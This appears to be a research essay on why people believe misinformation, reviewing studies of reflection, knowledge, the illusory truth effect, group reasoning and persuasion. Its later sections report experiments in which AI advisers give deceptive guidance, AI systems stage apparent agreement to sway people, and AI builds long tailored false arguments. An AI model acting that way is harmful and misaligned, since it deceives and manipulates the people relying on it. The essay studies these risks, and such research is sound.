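CRT: (0.210 − 0.262 × 0.290) / (1 − 0.262²) = 0.14

Adding the two measures of digital literacy lowers the estimates to about 0.21 and 0.11. These estimates are rough because the separate coefficients adjust for age, education and other characteristics, while the correlations don't. But they suggest that knowledge and reflection both still matter, although the apparent effect of the CRT shrinks by about half and that of news knowledge by about a quarter.

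This comparison may understate the role of reflection. Three questions measure a trait less reliably than ten, and when two predictors overlap, the less reliable one tends to look weaker than it is. When Meyer and colleagues corrected the CRT for measurement error, for example, the math test's coefficient for beliefs fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Reflection may also help people gain knowledge, in which case adjusting for knowledge removes some of the benefit that researchers want to measure.

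Many studies don't allow a comparison between thinking skill and knowledge. For example, none of the 15 traits in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* is a measure of knowledge.

Reflection may also help less when judging a claim requires knowing specific facts. That could be one reason CRT scores did not reliably predict discernment in Perez Santangelo and Solovey's study, which used statements by Argentine politicians.

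Sirlin and colleagues found a clearer difference between knowledge and reflection. When people had done well on the news quiz, a larger proportion of the headlines they were willing to share were true, whereas CRT scores and digital literacy made no detectable difference. The quiz tested knowledge of how the news media work, though, rather than facts about politics or disease. That knowledge helps people judge a source, but it may not help them notice a false claim in the middle of an argument.

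Teaching people is a better way to test whether knowledge causes good judgment, but the results are mixed. Sirlin and colleagues note that brief training in how to spot false news improved discernment in the United States and India, while an hour of media literacy training in India had no effect. Even when training works, it may do so partly by making people more attentive.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, instead gave people facts directly relevant to the claims. They asked 126 students in Germany to judge statements such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine". Before each statement, students read either a helpful fact (helicopters require fuel while gliders do not) or an irrelevant one. They were much better at telling true statements from false ones after a helpful fact (a gap of 4.1 standard deviations) than after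 an irrelevant one (2.2). This is unsurprising because the helpful facts came close to giving away the answers. But the students' ability to reason was the same in both cases, so they were limited by the information they had in mind. Many presumably already knew that gliders have no engine and only needed a reminder.

### Why people don't use what they know

Repetition makes this problem worse. People process a claim more easily if they have seen it before, and they seem to take this ease as a sign that the claim is true. Psychologists call the result the illusory truth effect.

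*Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies, with 2,196 participants, that tested whether ability or thinking style protects people from believing statements more when they are repeated. In the first study, students read trivia statements and, 5 to 7 days later, judged whether those and some new ones were true. Half of the statements were true. The students called 64% of the repeated statements true, but only 42% of the new ones. All seven studies found the effect, though it was much smaller for the political headlines in the last study, where repeated headlines were rated 2.01 and new ones 1.92 on a four-point scale.

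Repetition affected intelligent and analytic people about as much as anyone else. The data were about 21 times as likely if cognitive ability was unrelated to the effect as if it was related, and about 8 times as likely for CRT scores. However, each participant in the CRT studies judged only 16 or 20 statements, which gives a noisy measure of how much repetition affects a particular person. This noise could hide a weak relationship, although Lemaire and colleagues also found none.

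Knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew. This is an example of knowledge neglect, in which people fail to use relevant knowledge they have. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people gave some of these errors as answers to questions they had previously got right.

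How much protection knowledge gives depends on whether people consult it before or after the feeling of ease. Let K be the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they rely on ease, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have neither. The chance that they accept a false claim is then:

If ease comes first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If knowledge comes first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

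Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. When the claim is new, readers accept it 5% of the time, whether ease or knowledge comes first. After repetition, they accept it 24% of the time if ease comes first, but only 6% if knowledge does. Schmidt and Heck (2024) explain in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect* that, in signal detection terms, repetition makes people worse at telling true from false if ease comes first. If knowledge comes first, it only shifts their response bias, and only where they lack knowledge.

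Fazio, Brashier and colleagues concluded that people rely on how easy a statement is to process before they rely on what they know. But Shechter and Klauer revised the knowledge-first model and found that it explained seven existing data sets about as well as the ease-first model. They also point out that the original study sometimes counted a false statement as "known" even when only 60% of people in an earlier test had answered correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer.

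Shechter and Klauer then ran a new experiment with 198 people, which included false statements almost anyone would find implausible. Repetition still increased belief in these, but less than half as much as in true statements (0.17 standard deviations compared with 0.37), and the knowledge-first model fitted the results much better. Firm knowledge therefore seems to protect people substantially. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though, because the helpful facts in their study of German students did not detectably reduce the effect of repetition.

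Thinking about accuracy when a claim first appears also helps. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that repetition affected people less if they had rated the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them. With advertising claims, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues found in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that focusing on accuracy removed the effect. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, compares this approach to acting like a fact-checker and checking claims against one's own knowledge. Deliberation may therefore improve judgments partly by prompting people to recall what they know.

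### Checking the logic and checking the facts

An argument can fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, the claims it starts from, or because a premise is false. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have a false premise:

*All antibiotics kill viruses. Penicillin is an antibiotic. Therefore, penicillin kills viruses.*

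The conclusion follows from the premises, but a premise is false, because antibiotics work against bacteria, not viruses. Someone who reasons perfectly but knows no medicine can check every step and find nothing wrong. They may even believe the conclusion more firmly than a careless reader who doesn't notice that it follows.

The next argument has the opposite problem:

*Everyone with measles has a fever. Tom has a fever. Therefore, Tom has measles.*

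A reader needs no medical knowledge to find the mistake here. Even if both premises are true, Tom could have a fever for some other reason.

Each CRT problem supplies the facts needed to solve it, so these problems mainly test whether people can check that an answer follows from them. Corrections of false news can work similarly. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* reports that people who were better at deductive reasoning (drawing conclusions from given premises) changed their attitudes more after a correction. These people had read both the original claim and the correction, so they only had to work out what followed. Someone who hears a false claim without a correction has to supply the missing fact.

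Logic can sometimes help people make better use of the facts they have. A reader who knows that penicillin doesn't kill viruses, and sees that an argument claiming it does is valid, can infer that at least one premise is false without knowing which. But the reader has to know already that the conclusion is false, and people rarely know that when others try to persuade them.

To see how much knowledge matters, suppose a conversation contains three false factual claims, and a reader recognizes each as false with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of recognizing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 27% if p is 0.1 and 88% if p is 0.5.

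That independence assumption is optimistic, because someone who knows a subject well will probably recognize several false claims about it, while someone who doesn't may miss them all. In the extreme case, where a reader catches either all three claims or none, the chance of catching at least one is only 10% or 50%.

Knowledge neglect lowers these chances further, because a reader has to know the relevant fact and also think of it at the right moment. The probability of recognizing a false claim is the probability of knowing the fact multiplied by the probability that a reader who knows it will think of it. The table shows the chance of recognizing at least one of the three false claims, again assuming independence.

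| | Thinks of half the facts they know | Thinks of all the facts they know |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 10% of the relevant facts | 14% | 27% |
| Knows 50% of the relevant facts | 58% | 88% |

Reflection can help readers recall more of what they know, but it can't supply facts they never learned. In this example, recalling everything they know improves the better-informed reader's chances by 30 percentage points and the other reader's by only 13. The reader who knows little will usually miss all three false claims, however carefully they think.

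## Does group discussion let the better argument win?

The better argument usually wins a group discussion when everyone can check it, as with a logic puzzle. Discussion helps less when the answer depends on facts, and it may not help at all against a false claim that nobody in the group recognizes as false.

In a discussion, other people may know facts that a person lacks or notice mistakes in reasoning that the person misses. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose an argumentative theory in which reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange, to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments.

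People who want to persuade someone look for reasons on their own side. They can begin with the first reason that comes to mind, since the listener will object if it isn't good enough. Listeners need to be more careful, because a bad argument could mislead them. The theory therefore predicts that people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but judge other people's arguments fairly well. When someone reasons alone, nobody objects to their weak reasons, so they may only become surer of a mistaken first impression. Claims about what reasoning evolved to do are hard to test, but experiments can test whether discussion corrects the mistakes people make alone.

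### The Wason selection task

The best-known test uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to work out which cards you must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

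The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and there could be a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose A and 4, but the 4 fits the rule whatever is behind it. Only about 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*.

Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss the Wason selection task, a logic problem, in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 70 to 80% of these students solved it, compared with 10 to 20% of people working alone. Transcripts suggest that students changed their minds only when they heard good arguments.

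Groups should do somewhat better than individuals just because any one of their members may already have the answer. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, 41% of five-person groups will contain at least one solver (1 − 0.9⁵). The table compares how often groups of five would succeed by majority vote with how often they would succeed if a single solver always convinced the rest.

| | 10% solve it alone | 20% solve it alone |
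|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 1% | 6% |
| One solver convinces everyone | 41% | 67% |

If groups succeed more often than the limit in the second row, some must have found the answer through discussion even though no member had found it alone. For example, one person might see that the 4 can't break the rule and another that the 7 can. Moshman and Geil's groups did much better than 41%, but only slightly better than 67%, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many people would have solved the puzzle alone. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller improvement, from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups.

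In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that both laypeople and specialists underestimated how much discussion helps people reason.

Group discussion may help less with rejecting bad arguments. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian students to evaluate syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on syllogisms whose conclusions didn't follow from the premises.

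### Arguments or confidence?

Groups might also succeed by following their most confident member, since people who are right tend to be more confident. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy math problems. When the more confident person was right, all 24 pairs adopted that person's answer, but 7 of 12 pairs also did so when that person was wrong.

Trouche and colleagues used printed arguments to remove any sign of how confident the arguer was. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the three original CRT problems. After each one, they read a short argument by an earlier participant. Students who had answered wrongly and read an argument for the correct answer switched in 18 of 40 cases. Those who had answered correctly and read an argument for the tempting wrong answer didn't switch in any of 35 cases.

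The comparison behind this apparently large truth advantage isn't entirely fair. Students who had worked out that the ball costs five cents had probably already considered and rejected ten cents, so the argument for ten cents contained nothing new to them.

A later, more convincing experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. After reading an argument for each answer, 21 of the 50 people who had been wrong switched to "yes".

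The researchers then asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which really is impossible to tell, and showed them the same two arguments. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched. So the argument for "yes" was persuasive because of its logic rather than its wording.

In a larger experiment with the original question, people who were very sure of their wrong answer were about as likely to switch (42%) as those who were less sure (36%).

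Trouche and colleagues also had Swiss students solve this puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the correct answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that included someone who had solved it alone reached the correct answer, including five in which a single solver faced a unanimous majority. Three of the other 11 groups also found the answer, although none of their members had solved it alone. The analysis excluded one other group with a solver, whose members rejected "yes" because some people, such as widowers, might not clearly count as married or unmarried.

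The results were less consistent among 10-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the correct answer won in 14 of the 15 groups where someone had found it. On a third, about a stamp collector's trades, it won in only 8 of 13, and confident children often persuaded the others of a wrong answer.

### How far does a good argument spread?

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested whether correct answers also spread through larger groups. They gave the puzzle about Linda and the bat-and-ball problem to 226 students in 12 groups. In half of the groups, students could discuss the problems with their neighbors. In the rest, they could only see their neighbors' answers. Discussion spread the correct answer quickly, even when only 2 of 14 students had it at first. Only seeing neighbors' answers didn't speed up improvement.

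Majorities had no influence without arguments. When people learned that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen a particular answer, nobody who had been wrong switched, even if the majority was right. When they also read an argument for each answer, about half switched. Authority had more influence than a majority alone. When the researchers told people the correct answer without explaining it, 39% accepted it. But only 7 of these 22 people could then explain it, so the rest were poorly placed to convince anyone else.

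People who understood the argument could pass it on. Claidière and colleagues created chains of eight "generations", in which each person read an argument written by a convinced member of the previous generation. The arguments were as persuasive in the last generation as in the first. Of the 26 people who were convinced by an incomplete version, 18 wrote a complete one, which suggests that people worked out the argument instead of memorizing it. However, the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments, whereas garbled versions would also circulate in ordinary conversation.

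A simple model shows what this could mean for a population. In each generation, 10% of people find the answer alone. Everyone else hears N arguments from the previous generation. If at least one is correct, they understand and adopt it with probability T. The share of people who know the answer, p, settles where

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

If T is 0.5, about 18% of people end up knowing the answer when each person hears one argument, and about 49% when each hears three. The model assumes that bad arguments never mislead someone who already has the right answer, which is reasonable for these puzzles but not for skilful arguments about subjects people know little about.

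### Why facts are harder to settle than logic

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin used the term demonstrability for how easily someone can prove an answer to a group. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) listed four conditions for it. Members must agree on how to tell whether an answer is correct and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognize the correct answer when someone explains it. The person who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

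The two puzzles meet these conditions, but many questions of fact don't. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) compared the two kinds of question by testing 1,958 visitors to French science fairs, in 33 groups averaging about 60 people. Participants thought about one question on their own for five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbors.

Discussion raised the share of correct answers from 12% to 84% for the puzzle about Linda, and from 41% to 91% for a version of the bat-and-ball problem. Of the 13 groups given these puzzles, the majority was right in 2 before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

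Other groups estimated how many elevators the Empire State Building has (73). People's average error fell only from 55 before discussion to 48 afterwards. For the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup (145), it fell from 96 to 52, but the groups' average estimates were no more accurate overall. People with extreme estimates moved closer to the others, which reduced their errors without improving the group average.

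Groups can sometimes make a factual question easier to argue about. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes research on Fermi estimation, which breaks a quantity into parts that are easier to estimate. To estimate how many elevators a building has, a group might consider how many people work there and how many an elevator can carry. Groups that used this method made somewhat better estimates (by 0.26 standard deviations), but people who used it alone didn't get the same benefit. Discussion may have helped because members could criticize each other's assumptions.

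Discussion can also make people less accurate when they all lack a necessary concept. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and the speed of rotation, and more of them got it wrong after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments, given what the children knew about physics.

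### Judging news together

News is a more realistic test, because readers usually can't prove that a story is true or false. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021) had 900 Americans judge news items in groups of 20. After answering alone, participants saw a summary of their group's answers, but no arguments, and could revise their own answers twice. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that an item was true, from 0 to 100.

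Groups that exchanged probabilities were more likely to correct a wrong initial judgment. This makes sense because a probability shows how sure someone is, whereas people who answer "yes" may still have a lot of doubt. However, the experiment had no comparison group of people who reconsidered alone, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the items again.

Before the exchange, Republicans called more items true than Democrats did, by 7 percentage points in the groups that gave probabilities and 13.5 points in the yes-or-no groups. Exchanging probabilities reduced the gap by 5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant, while the yes-or-no groups still had a gap of about 14 points. Guilbeault and colleagues say that exchanging probabilities eliminated polarization, which slightly overstates the result, since the gap in those groups started about half as large as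 in the yes-or-no groups.

Other people's answers helped with news but not with the puzzles in Claidière's experiment. One likely reason is that most people judge most headlines correctly but get these puzzles wrong. If five people judge independently, their majority is right 84% of the time when each has a 70% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance. Exchanging opinions is therefore risky when a falsehood seems plausible to most people. Still, some groups in the news experiment corrected a wrong initial majority, perhaps because people who were right changed their answers less.

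### When groups don't share what they know

Even when a group has all the information it needs, its members may not share it. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which each member knows something the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining what they know. Groups tend to spend their time discussing information everyone already has.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member knew the same four facts about each candidate, plus two that nobody else in the group knew. Each member's information favored a different candidate. Groups without help mentioned on average only 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and 33% of these groups unanimously chose that candidate, which is no better than if they had agreed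 on one at random.

Other groups had help from OpenAI's GPT-5, which followed the conversation but was not given the right answer. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and suggested alternatives when a group seemed to agree too quickly. With this help, 57% of groups chose the best candidate, whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

But some of this improvement may have come from groups agreeing when they would otherwise have split their votes, rather than from better use of information. A choice counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with AI help were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one. When the AI wrote to members privately, groups mentioned 1.9 private facts about the best candidate, which was not clearly more than groups without help mentioned.

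In a larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator led members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions. The groups still shared too little to overcome the hidden profile.

### Groups that already agree

Discussion can make like-minded people more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. Suppose five people share an opinion. Each knows three arguments for it that the others haven't heard, and all know the same argument against it. After they talk, each has heard 15 arguments for it and one against. Even if every argument were sensible, the group would end up more confident than the full evidence justifies.

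The argumentative theory helps explain this, because lazy, one-sided arguments are harmless only if somebody objects to them, and people in a group that already agrees don't have much reason to object. Moshman later acknowledged that groups can be less rational than their members as well as more rational, depending partly on whether members respect reasons and each other.

People also tend to take agreement as a sign that a group is right. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows that this is often sensible if people form their estimates independently and without a shared bias. But five friends who all believe a false story because they read it on the same website provide little more evidence than one of them would.

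### When an AI misleads a group

An AI that gives everyone the same false advice can also create this problem. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), people made decisions about drones in virtual reality under a heavy workload. When an AI gave them wrong guidance, the majority vote of eight people was right only 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark for the best individual was 82.6%, so the majority outvoted some people who had judged correctly. These people didn't discuss their decisions, and discussion might have helped. But *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports that deceptive AI advisers also harmed teams that discussed trivia questions.

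AI systems can also make it look as if other people or other AIs agree. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI to a persuasive conversation and had it appear to be persuaded by the first, which made people more likely to be persuaded too. If one person has instructed two AIs to agree, their agreement is not independent evidence, but listeners may treat it as if it were.

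In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a suggestion if they thought it came from an AI, though this reluctance weakened as AI agents made up more of the group. This reluctance also depends on knowing who is an AI, and people in online discussions often can't be sure. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied teams whose members didn't know that some of their teammates might be AI.

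None of these experiments had people read a long, false argument from an AI and then discuss it among themselves. That would be the most direct test of whether group discussion can protect people from such arguments.

### Arguments that nobody in the group can check

A group has a reasonable chance of finding a mistake in an argument's logic even if no member would have found it alone. The three Swiss groups that solved the puzzle, though no member had solved it alone, needed no information beyond the puzzle itself. But in one of the large discussion groups that Claidière and colleagues studied, nobody had the right answer at either the start or the end of the discussion.

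To reject an argument that depends on a false factual claim, a group usually needs someone who knows the claim is false. Suppose each of five people has a 10% chance of recognizing this. If their knowledge is independent, the chance that at least one does is 41%, as in the Wason example. If they all have the same education and read the same news, the chance may be barely more than 10%. If nobody in the group could recognize the claim as false, adding more people like them doesn't help.

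The person who recognizes the claim as false also has to convince the others, and that is harder to prove than the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. If the others believe the objection half the time, a group of five people with independent knowledge rejects the claim only about 20% of the time. An AI that answers the objection with more false evidence could lower that rate further.

Trust in experts doesn't solve this problem, partly because people find that trust hard to pass on. Mercier (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, reports experiments with people from the United States and Japan. Most participants adopted an expert's answer on a visual task after seeing the expert's ability firsthand. But when trying to convince others, only a minority mentioned that ability, and people who only read about it were much less likely to accept the expert's answer.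 Someone who rejects an AI's medical claim because a doctor once told them it was false may have the same difficulty convincing a group. The group would do better to look up the claim in a source its members already trust.

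## Does careful thought favor truth, or whichever side argues better?

Careful thought makes people respond more to the content of an argument and less to surface features such as the speaker's reputation. This favors truth if people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. If they can't, paying closer attention to a skilful false argument may leave them more convinced by it.

### Two routes to persuasion

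Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, set out one of the best-known psychological theories of how people respond to persuasive messages such as speeches and advertisements. By elaboration they mean thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. People don't have time to do this for every message. They do it when they are both motivated, for instance because the issue affects them, and able, which requires relevant knowledge and freedom from distraction.

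People who think carefully about arguments follow what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion, and accept a conclusion if the arguments for it prompt mostly favorable thoughts. People who lack the motivation or ability to do this follow the peripheral route and rely on cues such as whether the speaker is an expert. Most cases fall between the two.

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. All heard a recording that proposed requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Some had read that the changes under discussion would start the next year, and others had read that the changes would start in ten years, too late to affect them. The researchers attributed the proposal either to a commission chaired by a Princeton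 professor or to a high school class. Half the students heard eight strong arguments, which cited evidence such as rising test scores at other universities. The rest heard eight weak ones, for example that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table shows the students' average attitudes toward the exam in standardized units, where higher numbers are more favorable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

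| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam could affect them | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam could not affect them | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam could affect, strong arguments produced attitudes 1.1 units more favorable than weak ones, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. Among students it could not affect, the strength of the arguments made a difference of 0.3 and the source made a difference of 0.7.

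Involvement made the students more receptive to strong arguments and less receptive to weak ones. It didn't make them harder to persuade in general, since their average attitude hardly changed (0.07 in the first row and −0.03 in the second).

The theory also predicts that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, will respond more to the quality of arguments. This has been harder to confirm. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, a study of 2,365 people found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but need for cognition made no reliable difference to this effect. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then tried a revised procedure on 1,219 people and found the predicted pattern, but it was much weaker than in the original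 study.

Petty and Cacioppo say that someone who thinks objectively is trying to find the truth but may not succeed, and that other people's thinking favors one side because of what they want or happen to know. They also predict that opinions formed through careful thought (the central route) last longer and better withstand counterarguments. If so, a careful listener who accepts a false argument will be harder to correct than someone who merely trusted the speaker.

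### What made the strong arguments strong?

The "strong" arguments in the Missouri experiment were not necessarily true or even sound, so its result may be less encouraging than it seems. Petty and colleagues took the strong arguments from a pool that had prompted mostly favorable thoughts in a pretest, and the weak ones from a pool that had prompted mostly counterarguments. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that researchers can construct strong arguments for such experiments even if they have to make up information.

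One of Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments, quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), cites a five-year study of Duke University. Average grades supposedly rose by 31% after Duke introduced a comprehensive exam, compared with 8% at similar schools without one. A student who thought hard about this argument would probably find it persuasive whether or not the study was real.

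In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe objects to defining the quality of arguments by their effects. If a strong argument is one that people like when they think about it, then the finding that careful thinkers are more persuaded by strong arguments follows from the definition. The experiment still tested something, since the definition doesn't imply that uninvolved students will rely on the source instead. But the definition leaves open whether careful thinkers recognize good arguments.

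O'Keefe thinks the strong arguments really were better by ordinary standards, and the 2002 study supports this. Two judges checked 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments against a list of critical questions, such as whether an effect could have some other explanation. About 25% of the answers about the weak arguments counted against them, compared with 3% for the strong ones.

However, people could reject some of the weak arguments without being good at judging evidence, because anyone could notice what was wrong with them. One argument *for* the exam was that it would make students more anxious. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, conclude that these experiments did not separate how well an argument supports its claim from how desirable the promised consequences are. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument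 Quality* (2020) found the same problem in other persuasion studies, where some "weak" arguments were in effect arguments for the other side.

The 2002 study therefore included an experiment that kept the consequences the same and varied only the evidence. Sixty students in the Netherlands read three arguments for an oral final exam. In one argument in the flawed version, they read that grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced the exam, but also that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The tutorials could easily explain the better grades.

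The flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But only 2 of the 302 thoughts that students wrote down about the proposal mentioned a flaw, although half the students had read the flawed version. Those students could have noticed the tutorials without any outside knowledge, just by asking what else could have raised the grades.

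Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, recommends measuring an argument's strength by the likelihood ratio, which is connected to truth. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, "trials have found no side effects" is no evidence that a drug is safe if nobody has run any trials, because the statement would be correct whether or not the drug was safe. But Hahn points out that neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether an argument's premises are true.

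### A simple model

A small mathematical model can separate the effect of paying attention from the effect of being able to recognize the truth. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

The model measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false). A 50% belief has log-odds of 0, and a 73% belief has log-odds of about 1. Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds.

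Suppose one advocate argues for a claim. The listener's log-odds shift toward the claim by

E(q + t) if the claim is true

E(q − t) if the claim is false

Engagement, E, is how much weight the listener gives to the argument's content. The advocate's persuasive skill, q, is how convincing they can make a claim regardless of its truth. The truth signal, t, is how much the listener can tell from the argument about whether the claim is true, for instance by noticing a mistake. The table shows where a listener who starts at 50% ends up if q is 1.

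| | Belief if the claim is true | Belief if the claim is false | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less engaged (E = 0.5, t = 0.3) | 66% | 59% | 7 points |
| More engaged (E = 1, t = 0.3) | 79% | 67% | 12 points |
| More engaged and more discerning (E = 1, t = 1.2) | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

Greater engagement alone increases the truth advantage from 7 to 12 points, but it also raises belief in the falsehood from 59% to 67%. The false argument backfires, leaving belief below 50%, only when the truth signal also rises, to 1.2.

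For a false claim, the shift is E(q − t). If q is larger than t, the shift grows with engagement, so careful attention makes a false argument more persuasive. If t is larger, careful attention makes it less persuasive. In log-odds, the truth advantage is the difference between the shifts for true and false claims, 2Et, which grows with engagement if t is above zero. If q is larger than t, the advantage in percentage points eventually shrinks, because belief in both true and false claims approaches 100%.

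This could explain why reflection works so well in headline experiments. A headline contains hardly any argument, so q is small. If q is 0.1 and t is still 0.3, raising engagement from 0.5 to 1 lowers belief in a false headline from 47.5% to 45%. The same increase in engagement makes the same listener less likely to believe a false headline but more likely to believe a skilful false argument.

Now suppose that two advocates disagree. One argues for the truth with skill q₁ and the other for the falsehood with skill q₂. The net shift toward the truth is

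E(q₁ + t) − E(q₂ − t) = E(q₁ − q₂ + 2t)

The truth wins if the false side's lead in skill, q₂ − q₁, is less than twice the truth signal, t. Engagement, E, changes how much the winning side wins by, but not which side wins. If t is 0.3 and the skills are 1 for the true side and 2 for the false side, belief in the truth falls from 50% to 45% when E is 0.5, and to 40% when E is 1.

Opposition still helps the truth a great deal. With no opponent, an advocate can spread a falsehood whenever their skill exceeds the truth signal, t, but against an equally skilled opponent they lose whenever t is above zero.

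The model leaves out surface cues, which should matter less as engagement rises, and biased thinking. It also assumes that skill works equally well for true and false claims, although some people become less impressed by rhetorical tricks when they think about them. But it does distinguish reflecting by attending closely to an argument, which raises E, from reflecting by looking for what is wrong with it, which may raise t.

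The value of t depends on the subject. It must be high for logic puzzles like the one about Linda, since people who had the right answer almost never abandoned it for a wrong argument. It seems to have been close to zero for the Dutch students.

Knowledge could help people tell true arguments from false ones. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, gave people a message that contradicted their opinions. Those who could recall a lot of relevant information apparently evaluated the message critically and changed their minds very little, while those who could recall little were more likely to adopt its position. But the study shows only that knowledgeable people resisted a message they disagreed with, and they might have resisted a true one just as much.

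### How a long AI argument differs from a headline

Someone who sees the false headline "Common painkiller causes dementia" has to judge it by what they already know about painkillers, dementia and the news. An AI arguing for the same claim can also provide a biological explanation, several studies and a reason doctors have been slow to notice. The reader then reasons largely from premises the AI chose. Careful readers rely heavily on how plausible a claim seems, and one that seemed implausible as a headline may no longer seem so.

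A long argument also makes many more claims. This gives a reader more chances to recognize a false one, but checking 20 claims at three minutes each would take an hour. The number of arguments can also be persuasive. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), participants who were involved in an issue changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two. Petty and colleagues suggest that these participants may have sided with whoever had more arguments, without evaluating any of them.

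Unlike a headline, which is the same for every reader, an AI can adapt its argument to one person. This matters because people differ in what they count as a good reason. Petty and Cacioppo describe research by Snyder and DeBono in which people who cared a lot about their image would pay more for products after seeing advertisements that appealed to image. Other people would pay more after seeing advertisements about the product itself, such as the flavors in a coffee. An AI can ask what someone cares about and choose reasons that fit. It can also answer objections as they come up, including one that would have led the reader to dismiss a headline.

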